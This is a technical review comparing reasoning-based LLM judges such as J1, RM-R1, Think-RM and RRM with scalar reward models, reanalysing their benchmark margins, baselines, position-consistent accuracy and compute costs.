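| RewardBench | 85.7 − 83.0 = +2.7 | 93.3 − 93.8 = −0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 − 68.1 = +5.3 | 82.7 − 82.1 = +0.6 |
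| JudgeBench | 42.0 − 30.2 = +11.8 | 60.0 − 56.6 = +3.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 − 45.3 = +3.0 | 69.3 − 65.4 = +3.9 |

At 70B the margins are small. On JudgeBench (350 pairs) and FollowBenchEval (205 pairs) they are within the noise, so the 1.7-point margin on PPE is the best evidence for online training. J1's loss on RewardBench is slightly worse than it looks, because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to select their models, while Saha and colleagues used separate validation pairs from WildChat and MATH.

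The margins are larger at 8B, but EvalPlanner-8B is a weak rival. It scores 54.1 on PPE, lower than the untrained Llama it started from (55.5). So 4.3 points of J1's 5.7-point margin come from J1's improvement over the starting model, and 1.4 come from EvalPlanner's decline. On RewardBench, EvalPlanner's training raised the 8B model from 69.5 to 83.0, though its score on ordinary chat fell from 92.7 to 85.5.

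Saha and four colleagues trained the 8B EvalPlanner themselves and report the same 83.0, so the baseline isn't a careless reimplementation of someone else's method. Four of the five also worked on J1. The EvalPlanner paper gives no PPE score for the 8B model, and the 54.1 appears only in the J1 paper. EvalPlanner's main experiments used a 70B model, and the recipe may need different settings for a smaller one.

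The difference in prompts doesn't explain J1's lead over EvalPlanner. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1-Llama-8B with an EvalPlanner-style prompt, which asks for a plan and its execution, and it still scored 59.0 on PPE, 4.9 points above EvalPlanner.

EvalPlanner can show that online reinforcement learning beats DPO for a judge that reasons, but it can't show that reasoning beats a scalar score. Another of Saha and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that question. They trained Llama-3.1-70B judges on 2,500 maths prompts and tested them on RewardBench:

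| Judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 84.0 |
| Trained to give only the verdict | 86.2 |
| Trained to imitate correct reasoning | 86.8 |
| Imitation followed by DPO | 90.5 |

Imitating the reasoning adds only 0.6 points over giving the verdict alone, less than the margin of error. The other 3.7 points come from DPO, which the verdict-only judge didn't receive. RM-R1's answer-only control also skipped a stage of training.

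EvalPlanner's baselines raise the same problem as J1's. Saha and colleagues focused on judges that also write a rationale, so their PPE results include DeepSeek-GRM-27B but leave out BTRM, which scored higher than it in the paper they took the scores from. BTRM's score of 67.5 falls between those of their two 70B judges (66.9 and 67.9).

### The same base with different data

DeepSeek trained the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama models on the same R1 examples as the Qwen models behind RM-R1's distilled judges. Whitehouse and colleagues treat them as a head-to-head comparison with J1 because both start from the same base models. But unlike J1, the DeepSeek models were trained to solve problems in general rather than to judge pairs of answers.

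J1-Llama-70B beats the distilled 70B model on every benchmark, but the margins vary widely. It leads by 0.2 points on PPE Preference (66.3 vs. 66.1), 1.8 on PPE Correctness (72.9 vs. 71.1), 1.9 on RM-Bench (82.7 vs. 80.8), 6.4 on RewardBench (93.3 vs. 86.9), 14.0 on JudgeBench (60.0 vs. 46.0) and 14.7 on FollowBenchEval (69.3 vs. 54.6).

Those last two benchmarks are the ones that require a correct verdict in both orders. J1 was trained on both orders of every pair and the distilled model was not, so much of J1's advantage may come from greater consistency rather than greater accuracy. On PPE, which uses one order, the same base model scored almost as well after training on 800,000 general reasoning examples as it did after J1's specialised training.

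### What position-consistent accuracy does to a pairwise judge

J1-Llama-8B's accuracy on PPE Correctness drops from 59.2% in one order and 58.4% in the other to 39.1% when both must be right. Subtraction shows where the lost credit goes:

- right only in the first order: 59.2 − 39.1 = 20.1%
- right only in the second order: 58.4 − 39.1 = 19.3%
- wrong in both: 100 − 39.1 − 20.1 − 19.3 = 21.5%

On 39.4% of the pairs, the judge is right in one order but not the other. A test that uses one order counts about half of these pairs as correct, while position-consistent accuracy counts none of them.

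A scalar model never pays this penalty. If it can hardly tell two answers apart, one of them still gets a slightly higher score, whatever the order, and a lucky guess earns full credit. Chance performance therefore differs a lot between the two kinds of model:

| Way of guessing | One order | Both orders required |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model with random scores | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise judge that guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
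| Pairwise judge that always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |

On JudgeBench, J1-Llama-8B has a position-consistent accuracy of 42.0%, which is below the 50% a scalar model would get from random scores. Yet the judge has some ability to pick the better response, since it gets 63.1% of pairs right in one order and 51.4% in the other.

The average over both orders is a fairer comparison because it gives half credit when the verdict changes with the order, as breaking a tie at random would on average. On this average, J1-Llama-8B scores (59.2 + 58.4)/2 = 58.8 on PPE Correctness, 2.4 points behind ArmoRM's 61.2. On the stricter measure, it would be 22.1 points behind (61.2 − 39.1).

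Position-consistent accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgment. The consistency reward raises J1-Llama-8B's position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness from 39.1 to 43.9, but its average accuracy over both orders falls slightly, from 58.8 to 58.3. The share of pairs it gets wrong in both orders rises from 21.5% to 27.3%. The judge reverses its verdict less often when the answers are swapped, but some of the newly consistent verdicts are wrong. This consistency may be useful when verdicts must be reproducible, but it isn't evidence that the judge is better at telling good answers from bad ones.

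### A newer base model in the later version

Whitehouse and colleagues added judges built on Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model from Alibaba, for the version they presented at ICLR 2026. The best of these, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, learned both pairwise and pointwise judging.

Much of the improvement comes from the new base model. On the conference poster by Whitehouse and colleagues, untrained Qwen3-32B averages 77.3 over five benchmarks, which beats the trained J1-Llama-70B (75.0). Switching from untrained Llama-3.3-70B (64.3) to untrained Qwen3-32B adds 13.0 points, while J1's training adds 10.7 to the Llama model and 3.5 to the Qwen model.

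The poster adds no public scalar reward models to the comparison. It keeps ArmoRM and BTRM, drops Skywork's model, and shows the two only on PPE Correctness, the half of PPE where J1 does best against BTRM. The other half measures agreement with human preferences. The strongest J1 judge scores 71.8 on PPE overall and 76.8 on correctness, which implies 66.8 on preferences (2 × 71.8 − 76.8). BTRM, a 27B scalar model, scores 68.3 on that half, 1.5 points higher.

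On correctness, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask has a clear lead over BTRM's 66.7 under most scoring rules, but not all:

| Scoring rule | J1 score | Margin over BTRM |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one order | 76.8 | +10.1 |
| Pairwise, both orders required | 67.0 | +0.3 |
| Pointwise, ties count as errors | 70.6 | +3.9 |
| Pointwise, ties earn half credit | 70.6 + 10.5/2 = 75.9 | +9.2 |

The setup in the last row is the closest to how a scalar model works, and J1's lead there is nearly as large as in the first row. J1's advantage on questions with checkable answers therefore doesn't depend on reading both answers together. It may depend on the base model, since Qwen3-32B scores 66.5 on the same test before J1's training, level with BTRM.

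Pointwise judges also gain more from repeated sampling than pairwise judges do. The 70B pointwise judge scores 65.0 on PPE Correctness with one judgment, 1.7 points below BTRM, and 74.8 when it averages 32 scores. (The five parts of the 74.8 result average 77.8, so the printed total may be a typo.) The 70B pairwise judge gains 0.8 points from 32 votes. Averaging breaks ties between answers that got the same score, which voting on verdicts doesn't need to do.

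### The scalar model trained on J1's data

The later version also adds the missing control. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a scalar model on J1's own training data, using the Bradley-Terry objective. They report that J1 scores higher on four of five benchmarks and averages 69.2, against 66.6 for the scalar model. The last column below shows J1-Llama-8B's scores in the main results.

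| Benchmark, as labelled | Scalar control | J1-Llama-8B | J1 in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 57.5 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| JudgeBench | 74.0 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| RM-Bench | 51.1 | 58.5 | 73.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 67.8 | 68.8 | 48.3 |

The JudgeBench and RM-Bench labels are almost certainly swapped, because 73.4 is J1's RM-Bench score everywhere else. If so, the scalar model wins on RM-Bench by 0.6 points, and J1's largest gain, 7.4 points, is on JudgeBench rather than on RM-Bench, where Whitehouse and colleagues place it.

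Even with the labels corrected, J1 scores 58.5 on JudgeBench and 68.8 on FollowBenchEval in this comparison, far above the 42.0 and 48.3 in the main results, probably because this comparison doesn't require a correct verdict in both orders. If it did, J1's average would be (59.8 + 85.7 + 73.4 + 42.0 + 48.3)/5 = 61.8, and its 2.6-point lead would become a 4.8-point deficit.

The lenient rule is fairer here, for the reasons above, so J1's lead is probably real but modest. The gain on JudgeBench comes from only 350 pairs, the gain on FollowBenchEval is well within the noise, and J1 benefited from model selection on RewardBench. The firmest result is the 2.3-point margin on PPE, which has almost 23,000 pairs.

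On the same benchmark, J1-Llama-8B scores 1.1 points below ArmoRM. ArmoRM, a scalar model of the same size as the scalar control, beats that control by 3.4 points (60.9 against 57.5), which is more than J1's lead over it. At 8B, then, differences such as ArmoRM's much larger training set matter more on PPE than whether the model reasons. Whitehouse and colleagues report no matching control for the 32B and 70B judges, which have J1's largest leads on maths and science.

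## Experiments that trained both kinds of model on the same data

An 8B scalar model was trained on J1's data, and six other papers made similar comparisons. Each trained a judge that reasons and a model that doesn't, using the same base model and preference data for both. The judges usually gain most on maths and code. On other tasks the results conflict, and some of the scalar models do better.

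In two of the papers, the baseline is still a generative model that reads both answers together, as a judge does, but writes only its verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) calls its version DirectJudge. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single network that can either give its verdict immediately or reason first.

The other four papers each include a truly scalar model. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a judge that reasons at length, and *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a judge that learned from human explanations. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) also propose hybrids that reason in words but produce a numeric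 score.

| Experiment | Base model | Training data | How the judge learns | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 32B | About 420K pairs | GRPO | Answer-only |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | 20K pairs | Supervised verdicts, then GRPO | Answer-only |
| Hong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6K or 4K pairs | Imitation, then GRPO | Scalar |
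| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 43K prompts | Reinforcement learning | Scalar |
| Feng and colleagues | Four Qwen2.5 and Llama models, 3B to 8B | 14K to 20K pairs per task | GRPO or a new method | Scalar |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.5K pairs | Supervised only | Scalar |

### Rivals that give only a verdict

Guo and colleagues started from the same family of distilled DeepSeek models as three of the RM-R1 judges, so their networks could already reason at length. They then used GRPO, sampling 16 judgments per pair and rewarding correct verdicts with 1 and wrong ones with −1. They trained DirectJudge on the same pairs to give its verdict immediately, but don't say whether they used imitation or reinforcement learning. The scores below are the main RewardBench and PandaLM results, with one judgment per question.

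| Model | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench overall | PandaLM agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 | 72.9 |
| Margin | +1.7 | +0.7 | −4.8 | +10.5 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 | 78.8 |
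| Margin | −1.4 | −4.0 | +1.2 | +7.4 | +0.8 | +2.1 |

The judges' overall lead on RewardBench comes entirely from the reasoning category, which consists of maths and code. Averaged over the other three categories, DirectJudge leads by 0.8 points at 7B ((1.7 + 0.7 − 4.8)/3 = −0.8) and by 1.4 points at 32B ((−1.4 − 4.0 + 1.2)/3 = −1.4). The PandaLM margins are within the margin of error for about 1,000 pairs.

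Special maths data can't explain the 10.5-point gain at 7B. Guo and colleagues built 180,000 pairs from questions with checkable answers for the full dataset, but left them out of the 7B mixture.

Skywork's public 27B scalar model scores 98.1 in the reasoning category, almost level with RRM-32B, so the reasoning gap doesn't necessarily apply to scalar models. RewardBench may make this category too easy. Wu and colleagues point out that in its maths pairs the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after an "Answer" heading, so a model could pick the right one without doing any maths. On the maths part of PPE, where a model must choose the best of 32 solutions, the same Skywork model scores 56.3 and RRM-32B scores 89.8. The PPE results don't include DirectJudge, so we don't know how much of this much larger gap comes from reasoning.

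Wu and colleagues took their 20,000 pairs from RM-R1's training data. They first used supervised training to teach each Qwen3 network to output "A" or "B" as its first word, then used GRPO to train it to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. For each model size, the "Fast" and "Slow" rows in their main results therefore come from the same trained network, run in two ways. The 4B network averages 76.9 when it answers immediately and 81.5 when it reasons. The 8B network averages 77.6 and 84.2, respectively.

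Their ablations come closer to separately trained rivals, because one version skips GRPO and another skips the supervised stage:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, answer-only, supervised | 86.0 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 76.9 |
| 4B, reasons, GRPO only | 89.8 | 85.0 | 55.1 | 76.6 |
| 4B, reasons, both stages | 90.5 | 84.5 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| 8B, answer-only, supervised | 87.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 | 77.4 |
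| 8B, reasons, GRPO only | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 | 80.6 |
| 8B, reasons, both stages | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |

When each model has only one training stage, the 8B judge beats its answer-only rival by an average of 3.1 points (−0.2, +3.3 and +6.3 on the three benchmarks). The 4B judge loses by 0.3 (+3.8, +7.2 and −11.8), but only because it often failed to reach a clear verdict on JudgeBench. Judges trained with both stages do much better, leading by 4.6 points at 4B and 6.7 at 8B. Learning to answer quickly first seems to make the later reasoning better and more stable.

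At 8B, GRPO changed the scores of the network's quick answers by only −0.3 points on RewardBench, +0.1 on RM-Bench and +0.7 on JudgeBench. The answer-only model therefore probably would have gained little from that stage, at least as Wu and colleagues ran it, with GRPO rewarding only the reasoning mode.

The two modes also make different mistakes. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrects the 8B network's quick answer in 25.7% of cases and spoils a correct one in 18.1%. (The sample counts are twice the number of pairs in the benchmark, so each order of the answers seems to count separately.)

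An answer-only judge is a useful control for written reasoning, but I would be wary of treating it as a scalar model.

Wu and colleagues' 8B model, which gives its verdict immediately, scores 79.4 on RM-Bench's easy pairs and 81.5 on the hard ones, whereas the scalar INF-ORM's score on the hard pairs is only about half its score on the easy ones. The answer-only model may be less affected by style because it reads both answers together or because it starts from a newer base model.

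### Scalar rivals on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Hong and colleagues used HelpSteer2-Preference, which has about 10,000 human-labeled pairs. For each pair, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote ten judgments. The researchers dropped the pair if none of the ten matched the label, and otherwise kept the longest correct judgment as an example for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate. They then trained the Llama model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict.

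Filtering left 6,000 pairs for judges that name the better answer and 4,000 for judges that also grade how much better it is. The scalar model started from the same Llama network and was trained on the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective.

The table gives the results for the 6,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 resembles the models' training data, HelpSteer3 differs from it moderately, and the last two benchmarks are out of distribution.

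| Test | Scalar model | Think-RM before GRPO | Think-RM after GRPO | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 75.6 | 74.9 | 81.5 | +6.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 71.9 | 71.5 | 73.3 | +1.4 |
| RewardBench | 78.1 | 85.1 | 86.0 | +7.9 |
| RM-Bench | 68.3 | 75.2 | 75.1 | +6.8 |

The RewardBench row uses the average of each model's four category scores. For the final judge, that average is 86.0, but the paper prints 86.35. The abstract reports an 8% advantage over the scalar model on RM-Bench, but the printed averages differ by 6.8 points (75.06 − 68.27). Those averages seem to give larger domains more weight. If the four domains count equally, the margin is 5.5 points (71.2 − 65.7).

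Think-RM beats the scalar model on all four tests. After imitation alone (the middle column), the judge is slightly behind the scalar model on both HelpSteer tests but already about seven points ahead on the other two. GRPO then adds 6.7 points on HelpSteer2 and nothing on RM-Bench. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for the in-distribution lead, but nearly all of the out-of-distribution lead comes from imitating QwQ-32B, a model four times the size of the judge.

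The in-distribution lead is also the less certain of the two. The HelpSteer2 scores are all consistent with a test set of 352 pairs, which would give each score a margin of error of about four points. The judges that grade the difference lead the scalar model by 1.7 points on HelpSteer2, 2.7 on HelpSteer3, 6.0 on RewardBench and 6.1 on RM-Bench.

The length of the reasoning seems to matter more than its presence. Hong and colleagues also trained two supervised judges that write short explanations, one on human explanations and one on QwQ-32B's. They score 67.8 and 67.5 on RM-Bench, just below the scalar model's 68.3. On that benchmark they write roughly 100 and 400 tokens per judgment, while Think-RM writes about 1,800. When the researchers trained Think-RM to imitate the shortest correct judgments instead of the longest, its accuracy fell on every benchmark.

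Some of Think-RM's lead on RewardBench may come from its prompt, which lists safety as a criterion alongside five attributes from the HelpSteer data. The scalar model has no such instructions and would have to learn from the preference labels that safety matters. Think-RM is 10.0 points ahead on safety (86.35 against 76.35), more than twice its lead on reasoning.

Lee and colleagues got the opposite result on held-out prompts from the same sources as their training data. They trained a generative judge and a scalar model, both from the same Qwen3-4B base, on 43,201 prompts covering general chat, maths, science and code, safety, and adversarial examples, and tested them on 4,799 others. The generative judge reads all the answers, writes a rubric and an evaluation, and scores each answer from 0.0 to 10.0. Reinforcement learning rewards it for ranking the answers correctly.

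They measure accuracy with Kendall's tau, the share of answer pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Test domain | Scalar model | Generative judge | LatentRM (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.662 |
| Maths | 0.606 | 0.541 | 0.685 |
| Science and code | 0.600 | 0.470 | 0.712 |
| Safety | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
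| Adversarial | 0.807 | 0.702 | 0.887 |
| All prompts | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.712 |

The scalar model beats the judge in every domain, including maths. If a tie counts as half correct, the scalar model's tau of 0.673 means that it orders (1 + 0.673)/2 = 83.7% of pairs correctly, 4.3 points more than the judge's 79.4%.

The data don't obviously favour the scalar model. Lee and colleagues trained small networks to predict the preferences from surface features of the text, then discarded the 40% of examples on which those networks did best. That should have removed many of the superficial cues that critics say scalar models rely on. But the test questions still come from the same sources as the training questions, and Hong and colleagues' scalar model was also slightly ahead of the judge on questions like its training data until GRPO training.

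The amount of data may matter as well. Hong and colleagues blame their scalar model's weak in-distribution score on its small training set, and Lee and colleagues had about seven times as many prompts, many of them with more than two answers. The two papers also used different base models and tests, so comparing them can't show whether the amount of data matters.

### A supervised judge in the RRC paper

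Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative judge from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, which has 40,500 labelled examples. They report that the judge ranks answers significantly better on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The control is truly scalar, but the judge was trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. It learned to write the explanations that people had attached to the labels, followed by the verdict. The paper uses reinforcement learning to train a different model, which answers users' questions and is rewarded by either the judge or the scalar model.

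The result is therefore evidence for learning from written reasoning, but not for or against reinforcement learning. The explanations are also extra supervision that the scalar model couldn't use.

Wang and colleagues' result seems at odds with that of Hong and colleagues, whose supervised judge, trained on human explanations, did no better than a scalar model on RM-Bench. Differences in tuning may partly explain this. Hong and colleagues tried between one and ten passes through the data for their scalar model and chose three for the 6,000 pairs, while Wang and colleagues trained both of their models for one pass at the same learning rate. The datasets and network sizes also differ.

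The ranking advantage largely disappears when the scores are used to train a policy. On AlpacaEval2, a policy trained with the 3B judge's verdict probabilities wins 31.4% of comparisons, compared with 30.5% for one trained with the scalar scores.

### When the score is a number but the reasoning stays

LatentRM, Lee and colleagues' own method, helps separate two factors that most comparisons change together. One copy of the network generates the reasoning, and a second copy with a numeric head takes that reasoning as input and scores the answers. The first copy's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct ranking, so the first copy learns to produce whatever text improves the scoring.

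This hybrid reaches 0.712, compared with 0.673 for the plain scalar model. A simpler hybrid, whose writer and scorer each have their own training objective, reaches 0.706. The generative judge, which also reasons but writes its scores as text, reaches 0.588. In this experiment, reasoning improves results, but writing the score as text worsens them by more. A direct comparison between a judge and a scalar model combines the two effects and can hide the benefit of reasoning.

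The hybrid improves most on the plain scalar model in science and code (+0.112), followed by adversarial examples (+0.080) and maths (+0.079). It gains only 0.013 in general chat and scores 0.079 lower in safety. It also uses two 4B networks where the scalar model uses one, so some of the improvement could come from the extra capacity.

Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the training objective. They trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness (20,000 pairs), instruction following (14,407) and maths (16,252). The judges had no supervised stage. Those trained with ordinary GRPO did substantially worse than the scalar models.

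Their alternative, Bradley-Terry policy optimization (BTPO), has the model reason about each answer separately and then asks it whether the response is good. The probability of "Yes", written $p^+$ for the preferred answer and $p^-$ for the rejected one, serves as the score. After averaging over several samples of reasoning, the probability of the correct preference is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

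Training raises the logarithm of this probability. The size of each update is proportional to a weight, $p^-/(p^+ + p^-)$, which is the model's estimated chance of getting the pair wrong. If the preferred answer gets 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, the weight is 0.4. At 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to 0.1, so harder pairs have more influence on training. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss weights pairs in the same way. Feng and colleagues argue that GRPO judges do badly because GRPO lacks this weight.

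Their ablation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct supports this:

| Model | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar, reading reasoning written in advance | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| BTPO without the weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

BTPO beats the scalar model by 1.3, 2.7 and 4.4 points on test sets of 1,000, 784 and 841 pairs. These sets are so small that only the maths gain is clearly larger than the margin of error. Without the weight, the maths score drops by 19.5 points, to far below the scalar model's. Giving the scalar model reasoning from the untrained Llama network adds at most 0.9 points, which suggests that the reasoning has to be trained for the purpose to be of much help.

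The failure of the GRPO judges is more suspect. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base, the pairwise GRPO judge scores 64.7, 52.2 and 53.7 on the three tasks, while BTPO scores 70.4, 61.4 and 85.4. The released RM-R1 judge built on that base scores 62.7, 52.2 and 55.0, and further training on the new data changes only its maths score, to 55.9.

Scores this close to guessing seem to reflect failed training or a poor match with the test more than what such judges can do. RM-R1's 7B judge scores 67.0 on RM-Bench maths, and J1's 8B judge narrowly beat a scalar model trained on the same data. Feng and colleagues do show that reinforcement learning on verdicts can fail badly where a scalar model trains without trouble, but I wouldn't conclude anything more from the size of the gap.

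### Maths and code against everything else

RM-Bench allows the most direct comparison by task because Hong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both report scores for its four domains. The margins below come from those results. Think-RM is compared with a scalar model, while the Fast-Slow columns compare the fully trained network's two modes.

| Domain | Think-RM, 8B | Fast-Slow, 4B | Fast-Slow, 8B |
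|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 72.3 − 59.5 = +12.8 | 87.2 − 73.1 = +14.1 | 89.4 − 75.7 = +13.7 |
| Code | 54.7 − 53.9 = +0.8 | 65.9 − 61.8 = +4.1 | 75.8 − 64.9 = +10.9 |
| Chat | 66.4 − 61.1 = +5.3 | 76.6 − 75.8 = +0.8 | 83.9 − 82.7 = +1.2 |
| Safety | 91.5 − 88.3 = +3.2 | 93.4 − 92.1 = +1.3 | 94.5 − 93.1 = +1.4 |

The maths margins are very similar, even though the base models, training sets and types of rival all differ. Together with the 10.5- and 7.4-point gains over DirectJudge on RewardBench's maths and code questions, they are good evidence that reasoning helps a model check solutions it hasn't seen before.

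The gain on code is less consistent. It is small for Llama-3.1-8B, larger for Qwen3-4B and largest for Qwen3-8B, and the judges' scores rise in the same order. Reasoning about a program helps little unless the judge can work out what the program does. On the code questions in HelpSteer3, though, Think-RM scores 7.4 points higher than the scalar model (80.3 against 72.9), while on the general, multilingual and science questions it is level or behind.

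Reasoning also can't supply a fact the network lacks. In Wu and colleagues' JudgeBench results, reasoning raises the 8B network's score on logic-style reasoning questions from 58.6 to 77.6, but its score on knowledge questions falls from 62.6 to 61.9. The 4B network's knowledge score falls from 63.6 to 58.0.

The judges' margin over their controls shows no clear pattern with model size. Guo and colleagues' overall margin shrinks from 2.0 points at 7B to 0.8 at 32B, perhaps because the larger DirectJudge already scores above 90. Wu and colleagues' margin grows from 4.6 points at 4B to 6.6 at 8B, and RM-R1 leads its answer-only control by 3.8 points at 32B. None of the truly scalar controls in these six papers is larger than 8B. Above that size, the best evidence is still DeepSeek's retrained 27B scalar models, which beat DeepSeek's own judge on questions with checkable answers.

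### Does equal data mean equal treatment?

Judges use far more computation in training than scalar models, even when both learn from the same pairs. Wu and colleagues ran GRPO for 400 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight judgments per prompt, for a total of 204,800 written judgments. Their answer-only stage makes two passes through 20,000 pairs, or 40,000 short predictions.

Training the scalar model for longer wouldn't remove this difference. Hong and colleagues allowed theirs up to ten passes over the data and chose three for one dataset and five for the other, so more passes apparently stopped helping. The scalar model could benefit more from additional labels. QwQ-32B wrote roughly 100,000 judgments (10 × 10,000) to prepare Think-RM's training examples. The same effort could have labelled tens of thousands of new pairs for the scalar model, which had only 6,000. Hong and colleagues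 describe scalar models as sensitive to the amount of data, so the extra labels might have closed part of the gap.

The filter also puts the scalar model at a disadvantage. It removed about 4,000 pairs because QwQ-32B's verdict never matched the human label. Some of those labels were surely wrong, but others may have recorded preferences that are hard to justify in words, which a scalar model can still learn.

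Extra supervision is less of a problem in the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, because their judges weren't trained to imitate written judgments. Their gains in maths therefore don't depend on a teacher explaining how to judge. But the base models had already learned to reason before judge training began, and the answer-only models used for comparison had to give up reasoning, their greatest strength. The gap might be smaller with an ordinary instruction-following base model.

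Tuning is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues searched over the same learning rates and numbers of passes for the scalar model and the short-reasoning judges, which is about as fair as any comparison in these papers. Wu and colleagues' answer-only model may have an avoidable handicap. Their formula puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss. That difference can't exceed 1, whereas the difference between a scalar model's scores has no limit. Even a perfect prediction therefore leaves a loss of −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31. The part of the update that depends on the difference falls only from 0.73 for a completely wrong prediction to 0.27 for a completely right one, whereas in an ordinary scalar model it approaches zero.

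The largest difference is in inference time. On Wu and colleagues' hardware, the 8B model takes 0.117 seconds to answer directly and 27.03 seconds when it reasons first, about 230 times as long. A developer with enough compute to run the slower judge could instead run a larger model that doesn't reason, and two of the papers include the scores needed to compare these options.

In Guo and colleagues' results, DirectJudge-32B scores 90.4 on RewardBench, while RRM-7B scores 82.2, or 84.8 with 16 votes. With one judgment each, DirectJudge-32B is ahead in every category, even reasoning (90.9 against 90.0), though 16 votes raise RRM-7B's reasoning score to 93.8. If the question and answers take up 1,000 tokens and each RRM-7B judgment adds another 1,000, then counting computation as billions of parameters times tokens, DirectJudge-32B needs 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 units, RRM-7B needs 7 × 2,000 = 14,000,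 and RRM-7B with 16 votes needs 7 × 17,000 = 119,000. DirectJudge-32B was trained on some maths data that the 7B mixture left out, but that can hardly explain its leads of 8.4 points in chat and 14.7 in hard chat.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their 4B network averages 81.5 with reasoning, 3.9 points more than the 8B network without it (77.6), and leads on all three benchmarks. Doubling the size did not make up for the lack of reasoning in their tests, although going from 7B to 32B more than did on RewardBench. Neither paper ran the comparison with a scalar model of the larger size.

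## How the margins change against stronger scalar models

Most of the claimed margins shrink or reverse against stronger scalar models. INF-ORM, which was already public when the four papers appeared, beats DeepSeek-GRM's best average and may cut RM-R1's lead to about one point. Skywork's 8B models, released in July 2025, beat the best averages of DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1. But the Skywork models learned from at least a hundred times as many preference pairs as any of the judges, so their wins are better evidence about the effect of more training data than about the effect of reasoning.

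### Rivals that existed in spring 2025

JudgeLRM came out at the end of March 2025, DeepSeek-GRM in April, and RM-R1 and J1 in May. None of these papers could have included a model released that summer, so a fair review of their baselines starts with the models already available. One of these was INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, released in December 2024. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) evaluated it again in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, alongside about two dozen other scalar models. The last two columns below use the INF-ORM scores from their full results table.

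| Judge | Benchmarks | Judge's score | Scalar rival in the paper | Margin | INF-ORM, Skywork's scores | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes and meta reward model | RewardBench, PPE (both halves), RMB | 72.8 | Nemotron-4-340B, 70.5 | +2.3 | 73.6 | −0.8 |
| RM-R1 Distilled-32B | RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB | 81.5 | INF-ORM, 78.8 | +2.7 | 80.3 | +1.2 |
| J1-Llama-70B | PPE (both halves) | 69.6 | DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, 67.5 | +2.1 | 64.3 | +5.3 |

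DeepSeek-GRM's margin falls the most. INF-ORM averages (95.1 + 64.2 + 64.4 + 70.5)/4 = 73.6 on DeepSeek-GRM's four benchmarks, which is higher than DeepSeek-GRM's average even with 32 votes and the meta reward model. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.9, which is 3.7 points below INF-ORM.

Adding INF-ORM to J1's PPE results would not have changed J1's margin over the strongest scalar model, because BTRM scored higher than INF-ORM there. Skywork's results don't include JudgeLM or PandaLM, the test sets JudgeLRM used, but on RM-R1's three benchmarks JudgeLRM's deficit grows from 14.5 points to 16.0 (80.3 − 64.3) against INF-ORM.

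### The same baseline, measured twice

RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM falls from 2.7 to 1.2 points if INF-ORM's RM-Bench score is 75.4, as in Skywork's results, rather than 70.9, as in RM-R1's main results. With the higher score, RM-R1's distilled 14B judge (79.6) trails INF-ORM by 0.7 points, although Chen, Li and colleagues state that the judge surpasses all previous leading reward models, including INF-ORM.

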